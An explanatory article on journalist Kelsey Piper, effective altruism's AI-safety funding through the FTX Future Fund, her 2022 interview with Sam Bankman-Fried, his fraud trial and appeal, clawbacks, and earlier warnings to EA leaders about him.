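# Kelsey Piper on effective altruism and AI safety after the FTX collapse

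## FTX, the Future Fund and Piper's position in 2022

Kelsey Piper is an American journalist who has written since 2018 about the problems the effective altruism movement considers most important, including the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. She belonged to the movement before she reported on it. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and within days Piper published a direct-message interview with its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He had been one of the movement's largest donors and had paid for research on AI safety. One of his foundations had also awarded a grant to the section of Vox where Piper worked.

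### The movement and its money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members tend to compare causes by how large a problem is (importance), how much further work would help (tractability) and how few people already work on it (neglectedness). In the late 2022 Vox essay *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, Piper's colleague Dylan Matthews, an effective altruist himself, traced the movement's start to Giving What We Can. Members of that group promise 10 percent of their income to effective charities for the rest of their lives.

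Some people in the movement go further and earn to give, taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried was the best-known example. According to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), he set out at 20 to make as much money as he could and give it all away, first as a trader and then as the founder of FTX. In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew on a since-deleted profile from the investment firm Sequoia to date the decision to a 2013 conversation with the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement. Aaronson took this as evidence that the charitable purpose was there from the beginning and wasn't added later for publicity.

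AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Part of the movement funds it because its members think AI could pose an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many of them also hold to longtermism, the view that protecting the future matters enormously because far more people could live then than live today. Matthews argued in Vox that longtermism matters less to the case for this funding than critics suppose, because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad and most of the "longtermist" money went to specific threats such as pandemics, bioterrorism and AI. He thought it fair to dispute the empirical assumptions behind those grants.

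### The collapse

Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. In the first week of November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's balance sheet consisted of FTT, a token issued by FTX. If confidence in FTX fell, the value of Alameda's assets would fall too. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, wrote that the scrutiny began with this report. Customers rushed to withdraw their money.

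In the week of 7 November, FTX paused withdrawals and looked for emergency funding. According to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*, Alameda reportedly owed the exchange about $10 billion because FTX had used customers' assets to fund Alameda's risky bets. The securities regulator of the Bahamas, where FTX was based, froze the assets of FTX's local company. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

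In November 2023, a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty of fraud and conspiracy for diverting billions of dollars of customer money to Alameda and spending customer funds on his own purchases (ABA Journal, *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management*). He received a 25-year sentence in March 2024. Just over a month later, FTX told the bankruptcy court that nearly all of its customers would get back what it owed them, Fortune (2025) reported.

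### What the Future Fund gave

The Future Fund was the part of the FTX Foundation that made grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in late February 2022 with Nick Beckstead as chief executive and a team that included MacAskill and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the foundation's money, with major contributions from three senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion that year. Reynolds described the plan as $1 billion at a rate of $100 million a year, but the fund's own announcement is the better source.

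By the end of June the team could report 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, broke the total down by cause and by the route through which the money went out:

| Route | All grants and investments | Total | Of which AI | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
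| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| All routes | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

(The columns do not add up exactly, because the team rounded its figures.)

AI accounted for 29 percent of the grants but only about 15 percent of the money, or $20 million. The category covered artificial intelligence in general, so that figure is only approximate for AI safety. Work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million, and effective altruism itself received $34 million.

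Most of the AI grants came through regranting, the fund's main experiment. The team gave more than 100 people discretionary budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and paid them according to the volume and quality of their grants. Regrantors recommended promising people or projects to staff, who checked mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved the grant within 72 hours. The method relied heavily on personal networks. Beckstead and colleagues considered this a strength, since most of the regrants went to opportunities they would not otherwise have known about. The open call took more work. Over 1,700 applications arrived in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4 percent of them.

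The largest AI safety example was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit on top of a language model. The team justified the grant as a contribution to methods for people to supervise AI systems at scale. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, was to receive $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A summer programme called ML Safety Scholars was to receive up to $490,000 to teach as many as 100 students machine learning and technical AI safety. AI Impacts, a research group, had up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of when experts expect AI to exceed human performance. The fund also made more than 20 smaller grants, of $3,000 to $20,000, to university students for summer research, mostly in AI safety, paying for their entry into the field as much as for research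 results.

None of these figures measures how much money had left the fund's accounts. The June totals cover grants "made", and the team expected to add about $25 million more soon, which would have brought the total to roughly $157 million. By November, the whole FTX Foundation had donated over $190 million, according to FTX's website as quoted by The Block, but that sum included climate and community programmes outside the Future Fund. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* relays a *New York Times* report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Because that figure includes promises and investments in companies, it does not measure charitable support for AI safety.

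The fund's last large AI project was an essay prize. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), published on 23 September, invited work that would inform the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. Prizes ran from $15,000 to $1.5 million. Entries could also win if a panel of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, found them informative. The contest was to stay open for three months, but FTX failed about seven weeks in. Beckstead then added a note, in a personal capacity, that the prizes seemed very unlikely to be paid. Aaronson, who was spending a year at OpenAI, had been thinking of entering.

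Open Philanthropy, the other large funder close to the movement, ran a smaller contest in place of the Future Fund's and accepted work posted since the original announcement. The smaller contest drew 135 submissions, and Schukraft (2023) announced first prizes of $50,000, a thirtieth of the Future Fund's top prize.

### Resignation, unpaid grants and clawbacks

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, though some accounts date the announcement to the 11th. In their resignation letter, the five signatories, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded them. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders, though they did not yet have a full picture of what had happened. They also warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable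 to honour many of the grants it had committed.

Reuters reported that some university researchers were left without promised money, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). Reuters found at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and over $13 million in university-linked projects altogether.

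Grantees who had already received their money worried that they might have to return it. When a firm goes bankrupt, its estate can try to recover money the firm paid out before it failed, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. This is known as clawback. By January 2023, FTX's new management was asking for donations back, and recipients had already spent some of them, according to AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations* (2023).

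The court-appointed examiner, Robert Cleary, later explained why the estate had a claim. FTX had publicly committed at least 1 percent of its fee revenue to the foundation, but the grants came from a variety of bank accounts, several of which held customer money mixed with the company's own. Cleary (2024), in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*, also gives the best available figures for money actually paid. The estate's lawyers contacted more than 300 non-profits that had together received over $200 million from FTX companies. By March 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from over 50 of them without going to court. These figures cover all of FTX's giving, and Cleary did not separate out AI safety.

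The court filings name one AI safety group, the Center for AI Safety. In October 2023 the estate asked for a subpoena against the San Francisco non-profit, to which FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reported the estate's complaint that the Center had refused to account for the money voluntarily. The subpoena request was not a finding that the Center had done anything improper.

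Settlements with the FTX estate varied. Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed several of the movement's main organisations, paid $26,786,503, an amount equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Its *EV updates* added that an outside law firm had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. That finding does not settle whether leaders of the movement had received warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct. BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, also returned all of its FTX funds. The charity evaluator GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary and had already passed it on to other charities. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less costs, and GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024.

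The position of individuals was less clear. The estate's lawyers had concluded that recovering the smallest donations would cost more than it brought in. Yet a lawyer at Open Philanthropy knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes one recipient who tried to return unspent money, got no answer from the estate, and decided to give it to a food charity instead.

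The threat has now passed for most grantees. According to White's *Not just one bad apple*, the estate had two years from the bankruptcy to bring claims, and it filed more than thirty suits within days as the November 2024 deadline approached, several against political committees and non-profits. It apparently did not seek an extension. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a legal note on the movement's online forum, advised that recipients should be safe if the estate had not sued them and they had not signed an agreement to pause the time limit. A demand letter alone does not preserve a claim. Grantees outside the United States may be an exception. One in New Zealand thought a claim unlikely but expected to wait out a six-year limit there.

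### Piper and Future Perfect

Piper founded Stanford's effective altruism group as a student. She also joined Giving What We Can and pledged 30 percent of her lifetime income to charity, three times the usual amount. She graduated in 2016, led the writing team at the recruiting company Triplebyte, and joined Vox in 2018 to write for its new Future Perfect section. Around the time of the collapse, her friend Aaronson called her a "leading Effective Altruist writer". In May 2024 she reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. She is now a staff writer at the magazine The Argument.

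Future Perfect was less closely tied to the movement than Piper was. Matthews described the section as "inspired by" effective altruism, and wrote that his editor and most of the staff were not effective altruists. In August 2022, Bankman-Fried's family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, awarded Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project planned for 2023. The foundation was separate from the Future Fund, and the grant is not part of the fund's $132 million. Under the grant's terms, Future Perfect owned its content and kept editorial independence.

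After the collapse, Vox paused the project and discussed what to do with the money. Matthews wrote in Vox that returning it was not simple, because nobody could be sure it would reach FTX's victims. Speaking for himself and not for Piper, he wished in hindsight that the section had not taken the grant, since it had put Vox's reputation at risk without helping its reporting. But he did not think the decision was unreasonable given what they knew at the time.

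## What Bankman-Fried told Piper, and what the interview can show

Vox's *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself* appeared on 16 November 2022, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Piper had spoken to Bankman-Fried over Zoom earlier that year for a profile. On 13 November she sent him a direct message on Twitter, but she didn't expect an answer, because people under investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Justice rarely reply to reporters. He wrote back late on 15 November, and they messaged for more than an hour. Piper confirmed by email that the account was still his, then published the conversation, largely as screenshots.

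Piper wrote that she had been trying to find out what Bankman-Fried really believed about right and wrong, behind the publicity, donations and lobbying. She was "appalled by much of what he said".

### Regulators, deposits and the bankruptcy

Before the collapse, Bankman-Fried had testified to Congress and published proposals for regulating cryptocurrency. Piper asked whether his talk of wanting good regulation had been "pretty much just PR too". He answered "yeah just PR", followed by "fuck regulators", in the exchange reproduced in *The FTX trial, day eleven* by Molly White, who writes a newsletter critical of the crypto industry. He added that regulators made everything worse and did not protect customers. Piper commented, in the version of her article on the crypto site ChainCatcher, that his approaches to Washington had been superficial.

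Within hours, Bankman-Fried called his remarks "thoughtless or overly strong" and said that regulators had an impossible job, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried says 'f\*ck regulators' in wide-ranging interview with Vox* (2022). An earlier private message also suggests that "just PR" was an exaggeration. In October 2022, many people in the industry attacked a blog post in which he had set out the legislation he wanted, and a reporter at The Block asked how much lobbying he still planned to do. He replied that he was going to stop, and that he thought his critics were about to hand the industry to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, "on a silver platter". Axios' *SBF's private messages with reporters revealed in court* (2023) published the exchange. His reply sounds like a complaint from someone who thought his lobbying had a practical use.

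Piper brought up Bankman-Fried's public assurance that FTX never invested customers' deposits. "that was bs, right?" she asked. "it was factually accurate", he said. She replied "huh!!!" and asked whether he meant that, technically, Alameda had done it. He said that was correct. By his account, the assurance was true only because another company he owned had used the money.

When she pressed him on whether FTX had lent the deposits out, he said that it was "messier and more organic than that" and that he had thought Alameda had enough collateral to cover what it owed. He blamed messy accounting, and said that each decision had seemed fine and that he "didn't realize how big their sum was until the end". He said that Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, was scared and that Nishad Singh, its head of engineering, was "ashamed and guilty". Piper asked if that was because the customer deposits were gone,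 and he answered "Yea". She wrote that people who had trusted him had lost their savings, and that this hung over the whole conversation.

Bankman-Fried told Piper that his great regret was filing for bankruptcy. He said that without it "everything would be ~70% fixed right now", and that the people now in charge were burning everything down out of shame. He gave himself two weeks to raise $8 billion. After publication, FTX announced that he no longer had any role at the company and did not speak for it. Piper remarked that if his mistakes haunted him, he mostly didn't show it.

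### The "ethics stuff" exchange

After the collapse, many people wondered whether Bankman-Fried thought it acceptable to do wrong for the greater good. A utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much well-being they produce, might hold that view. Piper had asked him about this in their earlier interview, and he had said that doing unethical things for the greater good was not worth it, according to CryptoNewz's *Prosecution in SBF Trial Reveals Telling Twitter Messages from Bankman-Fried*. She went back to the recording the night before their Twitter conversation, according to ChainCatcher, and reminded him of the interview when they spoke.

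He now replied, "man all the dumb shit I said", "it's not true, not really". Piper said she had thought it might not be. He said that everyone pretends perception reflects reality, and that some of the decade's most beloved people "are basically shams". She asked the question that made headlines only after this: "so the ethics stuff - mostly a front?" In the same message she asked whether people just like winners and hate losers, and whether that was how it all really worked. He answered "yeah", and added that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot".

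Bankman-Fried began to sort cases into quadrants by whether a person had won or lost and whether they had behaved cleanly. When Piper told him that he had been very good at talking about ethics, he answered "hehe" and said he had to be, because reputations are made of such talk. CoinMarketCap picked out the "hehe" as his most honest-sounding remark.

Some news outlets took all this as a confession that his altruism was fake. Al-Sibai's article was headlined *Sam Bankman-Fried Admits the “Ethics Stuff” Was “Mostly a Front”*, and Fox News also presented his ethical image as an act. If they were right, he used effective altruism to make himself look ethical. The movement would deserve blame for trusting him and lending him its good name, but its ideas would not have led him to fraud.

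Piper's question about doing wrong for a good end counts against this interpretation. She had asked about means, so when Bankman-Fried took back his earlier answer, he took back a claim about what he would refuse to do and said nothing about whether he cared about the good end. Evidence that he was planning, years before FTX existed, to give his money away also counts against it. That evidence isn't decisive, since a man who wants a good reputation has reason to give generously too.

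Some effective altruists thought instead that he had sincerely wanted to do the most good and had only pretended to accept moral constraints, which are rules, such as not stealing, that hold even when breaking them seems to do more good. On this view he was a naive utilitarian, ready to break ordinary moral rules whenever a rough calculation favoured it, and he lied about this because the truth would have alarmed people. This would be much worse for the movement, because his reasoning would be a version of its own without the constraints. Its members would have to ask whether their talk of maximising good had encouraged him, and how much protection the constraints offer if someone can so easily claim to accept them without meaning it.

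The order of the messages favours this interpretation, because "the ethics stuff" most naturally refers to the constraints that he and Piper had just been discussing. But the exchange supports only half of it, that he disowned those constraints. He did not say that he had used customers' money, or done anything else, for the greater good, so evidence of that motive has to come from elsewhere.

He may also have been describing how reputations work and saying little about himself. Piper's message contained two questions, and "yeah" may have answered only the one about winners and losers. Most of the surrounding conversation is about other people's opinions. When she asked whether he saw unethical conduct as anything more than "a judgment we bestow upon the losers", he turned to what people had thought a month earlier of Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance. If this was all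 he meant, his answers give almost no evidence about the movement's share of the blame. His line about "all the dumb shit I said" weakens this reading, because it concerned his own earlier answer and came before either of them had mentioned reputation.

A few readers suspected that Bankman-Fried was disowning ethics to draw blame away from effective altruism. If that was his aim, he pursued it badly, because he never distanced himself from the movement in the exchange.

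The interpretations can also overlap, since a person can want to improve the world, enjoy winning and lie to people who would object to his methods. Two weeks later, at a *New York Times* event, Bankman-Fried backed away from much of what he had told Piper and described the collapse as a series of mistakes.

### How far to trust him

Piper's interview was one of many that Bankman-Fried gave before his arrest in December 2022. In *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing*, White warned that he gave them all only to stay out of jail. In her view, he was replacing his image as a financial genius with that of a naive young man who had got in over his head. She thought he chose interviewers who would not challenge his evasions and turned down those who might. She still thought it useful that he kept talking on the record, as long as the public, and especially regulators and law enforcement, remembered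 why he was doing it.

White's warning fits some parts of Piper's interview better than others. Piper wrote to Bankman-Fried first, and she challenged him on the deposits. White herself later wrote that the article made people who had hoped for an innocent explanation realise that he might have been lying all along. The interview was a public relations disaster for him, and he asked Piper to take the article down.

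Prosecutors later took nearly the opposite view of the same messages. On 18 October 2023, the eleventh day of Bankman-Fried's criminal trial, they introduced the conversation as evidence through an analyst from their office. His lawyers objected that the messages were hearsay, that they came after the alleged crimes, and that the jury could misread "off-the-cuff musings" to someone he considered a friend. They particularly disliked the phrase "unethical shit" and the description of Singh as "guilty". The judge, Lewis Kaplan, pointed out that Singh had already pleaded guilty to six felonies. The prosecutor Danielle Sassoon argued that Bankman-Fried was more likely to be truthful with someone he trusted, in what he thought was a private conversation, and that his words showed that many of his public statements were false. White reported that Kaplan overruled every objection, and the jury saw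 the messages.

White's warning can hold for some of the messages and Sassoon's argument for others. Bankman-Fried's claims of messy accounting, honest misjudgement and a bankruptcy filed too soon all helped him, so they need support from someone else. His lawyers made a similar case a year later, arguing that he had acted in good faith while two businesses failed. His admissions that the deposits were gone and that his talk of regulation was "just PR" hurt him, so they deserve more credit. But this reasoning assumes that a witness knows what is in his interest, and Bankman-Fried was by his own account ignoring his lawyers' advice.

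His remarks on ethics are the hardest to use as evidence. If he once professed principles because they made people like him, he may also have professed cynicism to Piper for effect, and bank records can't show which he meant. The interview is good evidence that he disowned his earlier statements, but weak evidence of what he believed when he made them.

### The trial and the appeal

His account of the money is easier to check. The trial lasted from 3 October to 2 November 2023, and the jury convicted him on all seven counts, according to CourtDaemon's *Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive*.

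Bankman-Fried told Piper that he saw the size of the problem only at the end. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, gave the jury a different account. The Star's *Group chats, tweets and audio tape* (2023) reported that she broke down on the stand while reading out one of her old messages, and explained that the strain of keeping up Alameda's lies had become unbearable in the months before the collapse. Ellison and Singh had both pleaded guilty and had their own reasons to help the prosecution.

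Bankman-Fried disputed the prosecution's interpretation of his messages to colleagues. He testified that he told Singh a proposal was "probably fine" only to calm a friend in distress, Fortune (2023) reported. He also denied agreeing with Singh to backdate documents.

The bank records do not depend on anyone's memory or motives. Peter Easton, an accounting professor at Notre Dame, traced payments from accounts that held customer money. He found that customer money funded all of a $292 million transfer for an investment in Modulo Capital, at least $493 million of the $551 million that went into the crypto mining firm Genesis Digital Assets, and at least $384 million of a $500 million investment in the AI company Anthropic. Money from FTX's investors paid for a $16.4 million property for Bankman-Fried's parents.

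The defence answered that money in a shared account is interchangeable, so nobody can say whose dollars went where. It also seemed to find an error in one of Easton's charts, and it questioned an FBI witness's accounting method. CryptoNewz called this one of the defence's best days. But as White pointed out, the interchangeability argument works only if the account holds enough other money to cover the payment. Alameda was spending while it owed more than it had.

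On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld the conviction. The judges wrote that Bankman-Fried was using FTX "as his own personal piggy bank" while publicly reassuring customers that their funds were safe. They also said the evidence proved that he had falsified business records to hide transactions, according to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. These findings are hard to reconcile with the description "messier and more organic". Kaplan had already found, when imposing the 25-year sentence, that Bankman-Fried repeatedly lied under oath, and had called his testimony "often evasive, hair-splitting, dodging questions". Those words would also fit his claim to Piper that the assurance about deposits was "factually accurate".

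None of these rulings settles what he meant by "yeah". The jury had to decide whether he deceived people to get their money, not whether he wanted it for charity, status or power.

Bankman-Fried still maintains a version of what he told Piper about the bankruptcy. He says that FTX had more assets than liabilities before, during and after the filing, and that it failed only because too many customers withdrew at once. Some of its investments later gained value, and the Anthropic stake in particular helped repay customers, according to White in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*. But customers were repaid through the bankruptcy he regretted, and the repayments don't show that he could have raised $8 billion in two weeks.

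The appeals court did not need to decide whether FTX was solvent, because the Supreme Court had held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person who obtains money through a material lie commits fraud even without intending the victim to lose anything. The judges therefore called the later value of Bankman-Fried's investments irrelevant.

Kaplan refused Bankman-Fried a new trial in April 2026, and on 10 September Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, his two main questions are whether prosecutors may present victims' losses in a case of this kind and whether an $11 billion forfeiture order is constitutional. The government's response was due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). He has also applied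 to President Trump for a type of pardon that takes effect only after he has served his sentence.

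## Her statements on the movement's judgment and her duties to it

Soon after Vox published the interview, Bankman-Fried complained on Twitter that he had been talking to "a friend" and that his messages "were not intended to be public". Piper answered that they weren't friends. She could find no contact between them on any platform apart from the interview for her earlier profile. The argument moved to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where she replied at length to some members who thought she had taken advantage of him.

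### Whether he knew he was on the record

By convention, a journalist may publish whatever a person tells them, under that person's name, unless both agree beforehand that the conversation is off the record. Piper thought Bankman-Fried understood this very well. When she explained the rules at the start of their May 2022 interview, he was politely impatient because he gave so many interviews. He had also spoken on the record to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* in the days before he messaged her. Talking to the press seemed like a terrible idea to her, but she thought he had clearly chosen to do it.

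She added that investigators were going to subpoena his communications anyway, which limited how private he could have expected a Twitter message to be. She would have felt differently if they had talked on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Before publishing, Piper emailed Bankman-Fried from her Vox address to say she was writing about what he had told her and about his plans, and to ask him to confirm that he still controlled his Twitter account. He replied, "Still me, not hacked!" Piper had thought he might blame a troll or ask to take the interview off the record after the fact. He didn't ask, but she said that if he had, she would probably have worked with him to some degree, even though the norms of journalism would have let her refuse.

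The email is her best evidence, but she sent it only after Bankman-Fried had finished talking. In it, she told him that an article was coming and asked him to confirm who he was, without asking whether she could quote him.

Piper admitted that she had been less careful with Sam Bankman-Fried than she is with most people. She would normally hesitate to interview someone she thought might be under the influence of seriously mind-altering substances. She would also remind people that they might appear in the press if she wasn't sure they understood this, and she might check a particularly salacious quote before using it. In this case she felt "significant duties in the other direction", because around $10 billion was missing and she wanted to find out how that had happened and where the money was.

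Piper claimed that, with so much money missing, she didn't have to work as hard to remind someone who was willing to talk that he might want confidentiality. She had not promised him confidentiality, and she did not argue that a good enough reason would have allowed her to break such a promise, or that the ends justified the means.

Critics said she could have asked Bankman-Fried for permission to publish the messages, and one commenter was confident that she hadn't asked because she knew he would say no. In the messages, he had insulted regulators whose good opinion he needed, and much of the rest was just as embarrassing. This commenter thought publishing might still have been right, but did not believe she had expected him to be happy about it. Others said her casual tone and emoji reactions made the exchange read like a chat between friends, and that the movement should hold "the EA journalist"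 to a higher standard than the ordinary norms of journalism. Her defenders replied that journalists often have to publish things their sources would rather hide.

Piper partly conceded the point. She had first written that she thought Bankman-Fried was "comfortable with our interview being published", but later called that wording "kind of absurd", since he obviously didn't want the harsh parts in print. Her corrected version said he had known that she was a journalist covering him, that they were on the record, and that an article quoting him was coming. In another comment (*All of Kelsey Piper's Comments + Replies*), she guessed that he knew she was writing a story from their messages but did not expect her to publish the most embarrassing parts. She had thought he would probably be angry about the tone and contents.

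The correction drops any claim that he consented but keeps the claim that he had notice. Notice seems enough for someone with his experience of the press. But Piper seemed to think the ordinary rules require too little of journalists. She suggested that they adopt something like the Miranda warning, the statement of rights that American police must give suspects before questioning them in custody. Journalists would have to explain, in standard words, how quoting works and how to opt out, and could not quote anyone who had not heard the warning. She said she would probably support making this a norm.

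Piper believed Bankman-Fried had been expecting positive coverage. If she was right, he had a reason to perform for her, which weakens the prosecutors' argument that his messages show him being candid in private.

### Her independence from the movement

Piper also thought Bankman-Fried might have assumed that one person involved in effective altruism wouldn't hurt another. She rejected that idea, writing, "It is not my job to protect EA." She described her job as trying to make the world better by saying true things about subjects that matter. She told the forum's members that she shared values and priorities with many of them, but that her work came with additional obligations.

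So she claimed to be independent of the movement's interests but did not claim to be neutral about its ideas. Readers who doubt that effective altruists have chosen the right problems will find little reassurance in this, because she says openly that she shares many of their priorities.

The grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation to Future Perfect makes her claim harder to assess. She published an interview that badly damaged him, so the grant evidently did not protect him. But by then he had no more money to offer, and keeping quiet would have been risky for Vox. One of her defenders on the forum pointed out that Future Perfect would have looked far worse if it had seemed to hide what its donor said. Future Perfect's coverage of him while he was still rich would be a better test of its independence.

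Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had criticised the movement before FTX failed, raised a broader worry about such grants in a Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). She listed Future Perfect among the outlets that EA donors had funded, alongside university institutes and think tanks. She wrote that funding them all spread the movement's ideas effectively, but carried those ideas across barriers that normally restrain favours and bias. A reporter can be completely honest and still work within such an arrangement. Piper's defence of her own conduct doesn't answer this objection, nor did she intend it to.

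### What she said about the movement's judgment

Piper wrote much less about the movement's leaders and their oversight of donors than about her own decisions. She does not appear to have published a sustained critique of EA governance in 2022 or 2023. Her relevant remarks are scattered, and most are not about FTX.

In the interview article of 16 November 2022, she wrote that Bankman-Fried had done "incalculable damage" to everything he had recently claimed to care about. She did not extend this criticism to the people who had trusted him.

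Soon afterwards she commented on an EA conference in Berkeley, held about two weeks after the crisis, which had many no-shows and many late applicants. She suggested that some people stayed away because they no longer thought the movement was worthwhile, while others decided to come because they were struggling to make sense of events alone. The organisers reported that 22 percent of applications arrived in the last three days, compared with 9 to 13 percent at four similar conferences. This fits her second suggestion, though an organiser said marketing could also explain the difference.

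In early 2023, during an argument about sexual harassment, Piper made her clearest statement about how the movement should handle wrongdoing. Another member had wished the community had resolved a problem "internally" before outsiders exposed it. Piper replied that people should have trusted ways to report misconduct and should talk about incidents openly, including with outsiders. She called the insistence on resolving things internally "incredibly inappropriate" and associated it with handling incidents badly. She was also wary of giving EA institutions too much authority, writing that some kinds of social pressure are acceptable from individuals but become coercive when institutions formally back them.

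Later in 2023, former employees of Nonlinear, a small EA organisation, made allegations about how it had treated them. Nonlinear disputed many of the details. Piper thought some of its messages were consistent with an innocent misunderstanding. She was more concerned by an allegation that someone there had told a former employee that a few messages could end their career in EA. She asked Nonlinear to focus on answering claims like that one.

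The economist Tyler Cowen released *My EA fireside chat with Kelsey Piper, on Effective Altruism* in June 2023. They recorded the conversation before FTX collapsed, so it can't show what she thought of the movement's judgment afterwards.

These comments show that she preferred open discussion to private handling and took threats to people's careers seriously. She didn't publish an argument applying those views to FTX, though it would be reasonable to guess how she would.

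### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

The best public evidence about what the movement's leaders knew came from reporters other than Piper. In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* drew on documents from the period and interviews with seven people, many of them anonymous. The article does not mention her.

Bankman-Fried had founded Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Its early money came from donors in the movement, and most of its early staff were effective altruists. Within months, some of the staff wanted him out. Naia Bouscal, a former engineer, told TIME that they didn't know how much money the firm had, and that Bankman-Fried did not separate the firm's capital from its trading capital.

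In April 2018, Mac Aulay and three other managers confronted him and offered to buy him out if he resigned. In their planning document, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of "misreporting numbers", and predicted that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and all four managers left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

Around that time, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three of the movement's leaders, MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, according to four people who knew of the conversations. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when the article appeared. In 2018 and 2019, at least three people warned MacAskill personally about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his control of the company and his relationships with subordinates. In an email that TIME reviewed, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as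 "rumor".

Bouscal went further and said that MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call. She based this on speaking to Mac Aulay, a close friend, right after the call, so her account is weaker evidence than the emails and planning document.

Nobody told TIME that they had warned the leaders of specific crimes or foreseen a fraud on this scale. Prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after the first warnings. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee pointed out that people who left before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its improper relationship with Alameda. That is a good answer to the charge that the leaders ignored a known theft, but they could still have decided, based on what they had heard, not to vouch for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Elon Musk asked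 him in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

The 2018 complaints also weaken the excuse of messy accounting that Bankman-Fried gave Piper, because his managers had told him more than four years earlier that his accounts were dangerously poor, and he let them leave.

A later warning came in July 2022, when a member of a private Slack channel for EA leaders passed on a remark from someone in government. The official had been investigating a person for a crime and then realised that he was on CEA's board, or ran EA "or something". The message identified the person as Bankman-Fried. The journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported this in the *New Yorker*, and *Insider EA content in Gideon Lewis-Kraus's recent New Yorker* reproduces the passage. The remark was second-hand and partly out of date, since Bankman-Fried had left the board in 2019, but it reached the channel four months before the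 collapse. A participant told Lewis-Kraus that it drew "surprisingly little engagement".

### How the leaders replied

MacAskill first responded in November 2022 by condemning Bankman-Fried. In *A personal statement on FTX*, he wrote that the movement had emphasised honesty and common-sense moral constraints for years, citing passages from his own book and other leaders' work. He wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he "did not listen". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reported MacAskill's condemnation. It also reported that CEA's trustees had considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda but took no action, according to one person with knowledge of their discussions.

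In her statement, Piper responds to the charge that effective altruism taught people to break rules for the greater good. She says less about why the movement's leaders trusted Sam Bankman-Fried after his colleagues had complained about him.

When TIME asked about the warnings, MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions because Effective Ventures, CEA's parent organisation, had commissioned an independent investigation. MacAskill said he hoped to reply more fully once it was over. Karnofsky did not respond.

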